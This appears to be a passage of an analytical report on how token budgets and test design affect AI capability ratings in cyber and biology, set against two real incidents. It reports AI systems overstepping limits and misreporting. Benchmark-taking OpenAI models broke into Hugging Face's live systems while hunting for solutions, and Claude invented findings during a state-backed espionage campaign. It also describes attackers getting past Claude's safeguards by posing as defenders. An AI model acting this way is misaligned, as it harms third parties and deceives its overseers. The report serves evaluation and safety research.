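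The post also doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. From a base of 40%, a 25% relative increase would give 50%, while a 25-point increase would give 65%. The companion figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a gain of about 22% from 1 million to 5 million tokens, suggests a relative increase. The average gain on that benchmark was only 11.9 points even when measured from 64,000 tokens, so going from 1 million to 5 million is unlikely to have added 22 points.

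The FrontierMath result is weak evidence because it comes from only twelve problems and the spread between models (±11.0 points) was almost as large as the gain.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the end of each curve, which they defined as gaining at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with data on AISI's 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million. One point is a low threshold, so some models may have little left to gain, but their scores at 50 million tokens are still lower bounds.

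How a tester divides the token budget also matters. Splitting the same total across ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added less than three points, and on SWE-Bench Pro it helped only once the total exceeded about 23 million tokens. A long task needs enough tokens in each attempt to make progress. Newer models gained less from separate attempts than older ones, and some did better with the whole budget in a single attempt.

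### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI also uses its hacking puzzles to estimate 80% time horizons. For one recent model, which the post's text doesn't name, the horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The test with the smaller budget therefore underestimated the horizon by a factor of about six. The model, puzzles and required success rate were the same, so this is one of the better-matched comparisons on record.

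In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon, measured at the smaller budget, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sixfold error is about 2.6 doublings, so the small budget made the model look as capable as one from roughly a year earlier.

AISI's method may have made the factor slightly too large. It took long attempts and counted any that had not succeeded by a given number of tokens as failures at that budget. This compares budgets on the same attempts, but a model told it has only 2.5 million tokens may work faster or submit a rough answer before it runs out. A separate test with a real cap could have given a horizon somewhat above 40 minutes.

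For the best models at each date, AISI puts the horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a factor of seven. The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 4-hour one because it is extrapolated beyond the longest puzzle in the set, from only a few long tasks. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the longest puzzle takes a person 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. In May AISI also said that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

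The 2-hour figure is also odd given the May results, in which Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt with the same 2.5 million cap, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI fits its curve to the whole set, so failures on shorter puzzles can make the estimated horizon much shorter than the longest puzzles a model solves. The two posts may also cover different models or apply the cap differently. Either way, an estimated horizon of 2 hours doesn't mean that the model fails at longer tasks.

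Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. AISI fitted a trend to frontier models released over the previous year and found it about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In the time the measured horizon doubles five times at the smaller budget, it doubles eight times at the larger, so it grows 256-fold instead of 32-fold. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 at the larger.

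Those doubling times are not comparable with the earlier 4.7 months (about 143 days), which comes from models released since late 2024. Both estimates used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, yet the doubling time fell from 143 days to between 67 and 91. A change in the models covered, perhaps along with a change in the fitting method, therefore moved the estimate at least as much as the larger budget did. The steeper trend also depends on the newest models' horizons, which are closest to the limit of AISI's puzzles. The repeated tests are good evidence that a small cap can hide some progress, but the 60% figure is quite uncertain.

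AISI expects a fixed token cap to lower newer models' scores more in future, but the evidence is a bit mixed. Newer models solve harder tasks at large budgets, but they also need fewer tokens for tasks that older ones could already do. On the 27 hacking puzzles that all ten models solved reliably, the trend fitted by McFadyen and colleagues implies that the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. Mythos Preview's perfect record on the longest puzzles shows that a cap can stop mattering for a given set of tasks. To keep measuring the effect, AISI will need longer tasks as well as larger budgets.

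### Where a larger budget adds little

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps when an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an attack, but does little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the AI model that graded the answers may have hidden a gain.

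The plateau applies only to longer attempts. When the researchers split the budget into ten attempts and kept the best, the share of HealthBench answers above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. A patient who receives ten different answers usually can't tell which is best, so this gain is weak evidence about medical advice in practice. An attacker can usually tell which attempt worked, so counting any correct submission among hundreds is a reasonable way to score hacking but a generous way to score medicine. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench.

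Larger budgets may help more with attack than with defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of attack puzzles, rose with the budget, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, spending more money and using tools more did not meaningfully improve results, and the runs of the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, were not among the most expensive.

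The best counter-evidence on software comes from a February note, METR (2026), which measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a budget of 8 million tokens. The success curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. This was a preliminary result for one model in one scaffold, and 8 million tokens was already more than three times AISI's cap. It fits the table above, where software scores also stopped rising much after several million tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a check for a sufficient token budget among the steps of every measurement, so token limits should cause smaller errors in METR's figures than in tests with a low fixed cap.

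Other METR staff doubt that the curves flatten in general. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by joelbkr and a colleague, describes results on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The team expected the best score to level off as agents got more attempts, but it kept rising. Scores did tend to level off within a single long attempt. That may reconcile the post with the Claude Code result, since a time horizon measures success in single attempts. The post also notes that agents may not use their whole budget. On one benchmark that allows ten hours of work, several models stopped after two to four hours on average, so a tester could set a generous limit and still underestimate them.

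More tokens can't always make up for a weaker model. On the chip-layout tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with about 11 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with about 35 million.

Averages also hide tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. AISI reports that this happens on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, and says that the detailed work is still to come. Some of this could be noise. If two models both succeed 60% of the time on a task and each gets five attempts, the newer one will come out behind in about 37% of comparisons by chance. If the rest is real, an attacker who can choose between models could do better than a test of the newest model would show, even if that test had a very large budget.

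### A mistake, or a correct answer to a narrower question

AISI presented its small-budget results as estimates of what a model could do within that budget, not as the most it could do. In its May post, AISI wrote that the cap "understates what frontier models can do" and that it kept the cap to make horizons measurable and comparable over time. Its sample interpretation states that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate could be exactly right for that budget, and is too low by a factor of six only if someone reads it as the best a capable, well-resourced user could get.

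In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) replaces the single number with a curve of score against money, time or tokens. On that view, a test at one budget gives one point on the curve, and the result is wrong only if someone treats it as the score at a different budget. For a safety decision, the right budget depends on what an attacker would spend.

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the harder ones and close to $100 for a few. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for attempts on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, cutting the budget from 50 million to 2.5 million saves less than $57, even on the most expensive attempt. An attacker with any serious interest in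 the target would pay that, so the smaller budget is too low for measuring what a model makes possible for such a person.

Failed attempts also cost money, so Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $60 and one in twenty works, a success costs $1,200, still well within the means of a small criminal group. As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success first falls because more attempts reach the end, then rises as the agent spends tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker trying to save money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. Testers who want to know what the agent can do regardless of cost need to use larger budgets.

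Someone attacking thousands of targets at once, by contrast, has good reason to use a small budget and move on when an attempt fails, because 10,000 attempts at $10 each cost $100,000. A score at 2.5 million tokens may be a fair estimate of what that attacker would achieve. These costs also come from undefended test systems, and a real network may lock out an agent long before it has used 50 million tokens.

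Falling prices weaken the case for a low cap over time. AISI has since tested models that anyone can download, and The Decoder reported that running them on its simulated network attacks costs a fraction of what the leading closed models cost. One of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, although open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on that test. However, AISI also cites a software benchmark on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a program that would take an engineer weeks. At the price implied by AISI's $60 ceiling, that would cost about $1,200. Few testers could afford to run hundreds of tasks several times each at that price, but an attacker needs only one run to succeed.

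AISI now runs frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more tokens no longer let models solve new tasks. It has also released optstop, a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which frees computation for cases that are still uncertain.

Readers often can't adjust older results for token budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the benchmarks they used, including developers' reports, and 42 did not state a token budget.

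## Cyber ratings compared with two real break-ins

Two real break-ins show more directly than puzzles and simulated networks what a model could do to an organisation. In 2025 a state-backed group used Anthropic's model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Both developers had already published cyber test results for their models.

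### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

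The attackers built software around Claude Code that split each operation into small technical tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included surveying networks, looking for weaknesses, writing and testing attack code, and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operator's share of the total time was therefore about 1% to 14%, not counting the work of building the software.

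According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic considers this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What testers had found in Claude

Anthropic's report does not name the version of Claude. The likely candidates are Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which share a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) from May 2025, and Opus 4.1, an update from August. Any comparison with pre-release tests is therefore inexact, because the model tested may not be the one used in the break-ins.

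The cyber section of Anthropic's Claude 4 card covers web applications, cryptography, exploiting flaws in running programs, reverse engineering, networks and the Cybench puzzles. The Stack reported from the card that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench tasks (56%). Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 48 challenges for Anthropic. Opus 4 scored 31 (65%) and Sonnet 4 scored 25 (52%), according to Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published two months before the company detected the campaign, adds that the tests included simulations of complex networks and that Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach when something failed.

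Most of what Claude did in the campaign was within reach of a model with those results. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, and Anthropic saw little custom malware or advanced exploit development. Anthropic had not described its models as weak hackers either. It says in its web post about the campaign that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

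Some evidence suggests that the tests missed Claude's ability to sustain long attacks. The group attacked several targets at once, and Claude kept track of operations that lasted for days, which separate puzzles don't measure, though the attackers' software helped by keeping the overall state of each attack and combining results from many sessions. Anthropic says it had predicted further improvement but was struck by how quickly it came at scale. Its forecast may have been too low, but that forecast depended on how fast attackers would learn to use the models as well as on what the models could do.

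Claude's invented results suggest that puzzle scores may err in the other direction, overstating how much of a real operation the model could run unsupervised. On a hacking puzzle, a made-up answer doesn't match the flag, so the model loses only that attempt. A real network has no flag to compare against, so a person has to check the false report. No one has published a test of the same model in both settings, so the size of this error is unknown.

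### Doubts about the campaign evidence

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more cautious account in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said it was not fully automatic. People had to build the software around Claude, which he described as the hardest part. He estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more work.

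Klein's uplift estimate of ten people combines the contributions of Claude and the attackers' software. The 80 to 90% figure measures only Claude's share of the tactical work, after people had finished the most difficult preparation. Neither figure shows how much better the group did with Claude than it would have done with the same software and an ordinary automated scanner.

Outside experts raised the same issue. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf and criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others look for the same attack.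 Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with partners. Experts quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably played down the human role.

Some of the coverage exaggerated the campaign's success. CyberScoop's summary says the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic's report says the group targeted about 30 and got into a handful.

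If the sceptics are right, Claude did less than Anthropic claims, which weakens the case that pre-release tests underestimated it. Even if Anthropic is right, the campaign consisted mainly of skills that the tests had already found. Neither account shows whether the tests were too low or too high.

### Safeguard failures and capability errors

The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security professionals doing defensive work. This was a failure of safeguards, the measures meant to prevent people from using a model to cause harm. Testers often measure a model with its refusals off, so getting past the refusals doesn't show that the capability estimate was too low. The estimate was too low only if the model then did more than the testers had found.

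Suppose testers switch off a model's refusals and find that it can complete 12 steps of a 20-step attack. If an attacker tricks the released model into helping and reaches step 10, the safeguards failed, but the result is consistent with the estimate. If the attacker reaches step 18, the estimate was also too low, with a signed error of −6 steps.

| What happens after release | Safeguards | Capability estimate |
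|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets the model to do something testers had seen it do | Failed | Stands |
| An attacker gets the model to do something testers had concluded it could not do | Failed | Too low |
| The model refuses to do something testers had seen it do | Worked | Stands |
| The model tries but fails at something testers had seen it do | Not the cause | Possibly too high |

The 2025 campaign mostly fits the first row. The invented results partly fit the last row, although the attackers' software or the difficulty of the targets may explain some of them. Either kind of failure can be equally serious for a release decision, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the developer measured the model correctly.

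### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on June 26, 2026, and released it on July 9 with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The card rates the model under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which has a High threshold for hacking and a more demanding Critical one.

A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have protected them reasonably well, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

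- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI rated Sol High rather than Critical. According to the card's summary, the model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing it was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Several tests contributed to that judgement, some run by OpenAI and others by Irregular and AISI, which both had access before release.

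| Test | Tester | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | OpenAI | Solve 63 puzzles that an earlier model seldom solved | 96.7% | Lower |
| VulnLMP | OpenAI | Find and exploit flaws in widely used, hardened software | Strong leads, no complete attack | Got less far on at least one flaw |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Break into current commercial and open-source products | 19 of 197 | 11 of 205 |
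| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out long attacks with several stages | 28% of attempts | About 25% |
| The Last Ones | AISI | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | AISI | Attack a simulated network with extra protections | Never finished; reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts | Reached step 21 in 1 of 10 attempts |

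VulnLMP was the only test that OpenAI listed under the Critical threshold. Sol had the source code of real software, including web browsers, and large amounts of computation, and could follow many lines of investigation in parallel for days. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead and required reproducible proof before it counted a flaw as exploitable. Sol found credible flaws and gained partial control in some cases. With one flaw, it got further than GPT-5.5, which had only been able to crash the program.

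Sol never produced a complete working attack in VulnLMP, even though OpenAI supervised and redirected the runs. OpenAI attributed this to poor judgement in developing exploits. The model struggled to tell which leads deserved more work and to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. OpenAI took the result as evidence that Sol's capability was High rather than Critical.

Irregular's results on real products made Sol look more dangerous. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, FrontierCyber uses ordinary products with no planted flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Sol found zero-days in a widely used open-source database and in current phones from a major vendor, including those with the latest security updates. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit the database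 flaw. In a third case, Sol found a security fix that developers had published 55 minutes before the test began, worked out the flaw behind it and exploited the unpatched version within about five hours. The next release, which contained the fix, came out four days later.

Irregular still judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe of these flaws. The difference between 19 of 197 and 11 of 205 is about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so it could be due to chance. Irregular ran these tests without the cyber safeguards OpenAI uses for the released model. It reported that Sol had clear limitations in attacking hardened targets, coordinating an operation and avoiding detection.

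AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to attack. AISI cautioned that its test networks were much simpler and smaller than real ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, within days of the card's publication, Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and were looking for its solutions. OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses on released models because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability.

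The safeguards make the break-in easier to interpret than the Claude campaign, because nobody had to trick the models into cooperating and Irregular's pre-release tests had also run without the release safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on the company's released models would have prevented the incident. That claim is about the product customers use and doesn't change what the models were able to do.

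OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. AISI's tests had shown models such as Sol sustaining long, multi-step attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI concluded that agents working together can get around production security controls and "successfully attack hardened production environments".

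The incident also depended on the models' propensity, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do. In simulations based on the incident, OpenAI found that Sol without production safeguards tried to compromise off-limits systems in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable hacker, never tried. A break-in shows that a model had the ability, but because a more capable model may not attempt one, a lack of break-ins is only weak evidence that a model couldn't carry one out.

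### The case that the rating was too low

The July card said that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A few days later, Sol took part in an autonomous attack on what OpenAI itself calls hardened environments. If Sol had acted alone, the attack would plainly contradict the card's statement.

The High rating is harder to fault than the sentence. High already covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", while Critical requires a novel attack on "hardened" ones, and the definitions give no measure for telling the two kinds of target apart. If a well-run technology company such as Hugging Face is only reasonably hardened, the break-in is within a High model's abilities. If it counts as hardened, the break-in looks close to the second condition for Critical. OpenAI had given the models a set of exercises to solve, and nobody had directed them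 to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's tests did not measure that second condition very well. VulnLMP covers the first condition, flaws in individual pieces of software. The closest tests of a whole attack, from AISI and Irregular, gave mixed results. Sol usually finished the simulated network with weak security, never finished the one with more protections, and succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts at Irregular's long scenarios. OpenAI's evidence was therefore weakest for attacks like this break-in.

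The tests may also have involved less effort than the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes a collective of agents that shared discoveries and built on one another's progress. Agents tested separately could score below what such a group can achieve, much as small token budgets lowered AISI's scores. VulnLMP allowed parallel work, but its results don't show how much Sol would gain from such cooperation. If cooperation would have raised its score, the test under-elicited Sol even though OpenAI spent a lot of computation on it.

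One break-in isn't enough to meet the first condition, which requires exploits for many critical systems and at all levels of severity. Sol's failure to complete a VulnLMP attack is direct evidence against Sol meeting that condition, and the break-in does little to contradict that evidence.

### How much the unreleased model explains

The strongest defence of Sol's rating is that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model primarily drove the intrusion, though Sol was also involved. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and in July described it as even more capable than Sol. The system card had rated only the three GPT-5.6 models, so an attack led by another model is not a direct test of Sol's rating.

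There are two reasons not to rely entirely on this explanation. First, the account of each model's role comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its published rating was sound, although it did engage outside experts to validate its main findings. Second, OpenAI's first statement also named Sol and used AISI's results for models like it to argue that tested abilities carry over to real settings. That inference makes sense only if the incident is evidence about models like Sol as well as about the prototype.

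Separating the two models' contributions would take a controlled experiment in which Sol attempts a comparable attack on a realistic copy of the target, without the other model or its discoveries. OpenAI's published tests after the incident measured how often Sol attempted such attacks, not how often it could complete one alone. Until someone runs such an experiment, Sol's contribution could be anywhere from minor to essential.

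The prototype's role does expose a gap in the ratings. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so outsiders had no system card showing how capable it was. A pre-release estimate can be accurate for the public model while the company is already using a stronger one internally.

### Whether published benchmarks had already implied the ability

*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 22, 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the models' ability to do this was not surprising, though the exact details would have been hard to predict. It cited several independent benchmarks that together showed frontier models finding flaws in real software, building exploits and taking over realistic networks.

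Epoch AI cited Irregular's zero-days and AISI's finding that both Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could take over a simulated company network. It also cited an earlier Mythos model that had built a browser exploit more reliable than the best human attempts. Mythos and Sol were both far above the previous trend on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks.

On this view the tests were roughly right, and any mistake came later, in the conclusions people drew from the scores. Developers need better tests if the old ones were too easy or too short, but if the scores were accurate, they need to reconsider what 19 out of 197 on real products implies. Each success was a break-in to a system that people use, and an attacker who can try 197 targets may be satisfied with 19.

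Epoch AI's argument is persuasive about individual skills but weaker about a complete attack. Epoch AI says that Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated network, but the system card reports seven successes in ten attempts on one network and none on the other. Irregular had concluded that Sol could not reliably carry out many kinds of operation from start to finish. A reader of these results in early July could have predicted that such a model would find unknown flaws in real products. To predict a successful attack on a live company, the reader would also have had to assume that the model could combine those skills under real conditions, which nobody had tested.

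Epoch AI also published its argument a day after OpenAI's disclosure. Most of the Sol figures it used were in the system card by July 9, so it wasn't relying on new evidence. But the card also gave reasons to expect failure, which are easier to overlook in hindsight. A forecast made before the incident would have supported the argument much more strongly.

The three explanations are partly compatible. The benchmarks showed most of the component skills, the unreleased model probably supplied much of the ability to combine them, and the card's claim about hardened targets was stronger than the tests justified. If that claim was wrong about Sol, it underestimated Sol's capability. The public evidence doesn't establish that Sol met the Critical threshold.

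### OpenAI's ratings after the break-in

OpenAI kept Sol at High in August. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August 6 system card for an updated version of Sol in ChatGPT, placed the new version below Critical because its measured abilities were similar to those of the July version, "which are also below Critical". The August rating therefore isn't an independent check of the July one.

The August card also included 13 simulated attack scenarios, 12 of which have a result for the updated Sol. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. Sol passed 10 of the 12, failing one that required hijacking a network's certificates and address system and another that required getting around a firewall. GPT-5.5 had passed 11 of the same 12. These results are no evidence that the update made the model a better hacker, and a one-scenario difference is only weak evidence that it made the model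 worse.

The card's introduction says that OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what the models can do, but its section on capability thresholds calls the results a lower bound. "Lower bound" is the better description for a safety decision. The Hugging Face incident showed agents doing something that no published test had measured.

The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the still unreleased Astra. It stated that Astra had not been involved in the break-in and that earlier models, including Sol, had been at the High level. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and called it the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI had therefore not raised Sol's rating by then, although it had said in late July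 that it would take the results of its incident review to the bodies that oversee the framework.

OpenAI now accepts results like Astra's as proof of Critical capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that set, Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found two zero-days in the process.

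In expert-led tests, Astra also built a complete attack on a hardened browser, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. Sol had not managed a complete attack on any software in VulnLMP, so the two ratings are consistent for attacks on individual products. In its public case for Astra, OpenAI says much less about the other route to Critical, a novel attack on an organisation from start to finish. The Hugging Face break-in most resembles that route.

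## Biology and medicine: test scores compared with trials on people

Growing a virus takes a person at a laboratory bench, whereas a model can break into a computer network on its own. Ratings of biological risk therefore depend on what people manage to do with a model's answers, as does the value of its medical advice. Researchers in both fields have run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets to use the model, and the results differ greatly from the test scores.

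### What models scored in mid-2025

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical laboratory knowledge, mainly methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions require interpreting an image. In the hardest format, a model gets a question right only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

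*Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on the test it introduced, although they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at the experts' average, and all three Claude models it compared in May 2025 scored above it.

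Results on other tests were more mixed. The table includes some results from AISI and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a product that can browse the web and run code for its user.

| Test | Tester | Experts' score | Models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic | 22.1% on average | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 all higher |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | OpenAI | 40% on average | All models higher, including GPT-4o |
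| Open-ended biology troubleshooting | AISI | 44% | Best models almost 90% higher, in relative terms |
| Knowledge that people usually pick up only through hands-on work | OpenAI | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% by consensus | All models between the two |
| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols | OpenAI | 42% median, 54% by consensus | All models below both |

OpenAI initially reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert's score. It later removed more cases in which the model could have found the answer online, and o3's score fell below the median. The initial estimate was therefore too high by at least one percentage point.

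Counting only the best of many attempts inflates a model's score in biology, as it does on medical questions. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on a set of unusual biology questions, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right.

### Ratings made as a precaution

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy requires these protections if a model reaches the relevant threshold, or if Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. It later said that test scores had improved so much that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that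 the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds develop such weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry, the first of its products to receive that rating, according to Fortune (2025). The High threshold is the ability to give meaningful help to a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its previous models had been close to the threshold, and the company worried that a series of small improvements could take a model past it. In August, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for the same reason.

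Anthropic also had direct evidence of uplift in planning from a controlled trial, in which participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as those with only the internet. Neither company claimed that its model had definitely reached the threshold, only that it could not rule this out. A later trial that finds little uplift would suggest that the safeguards were stricter than necessary. It would contradict the companies' stated reason for them only if it was precise enough to rule out a dangerous amount of help.

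Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who tested the agent for OpenAI had expected beginners to struggle. Each spent three to five hours with a version that refused few requests. They saw substantial potential uplift, mostly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought undergraduates would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent also gave some wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

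### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that was already under way and measured what beginners could do. The researchers, mostly at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

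The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet without AI tools. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before assignment, but none received any in laboratory methods. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

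The five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards.

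Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table also gives the rates for single tasks, some of them calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
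| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and attendance could depend on how well people were doing.

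### What the trial can exclude

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead, with a 7.8% success rate.

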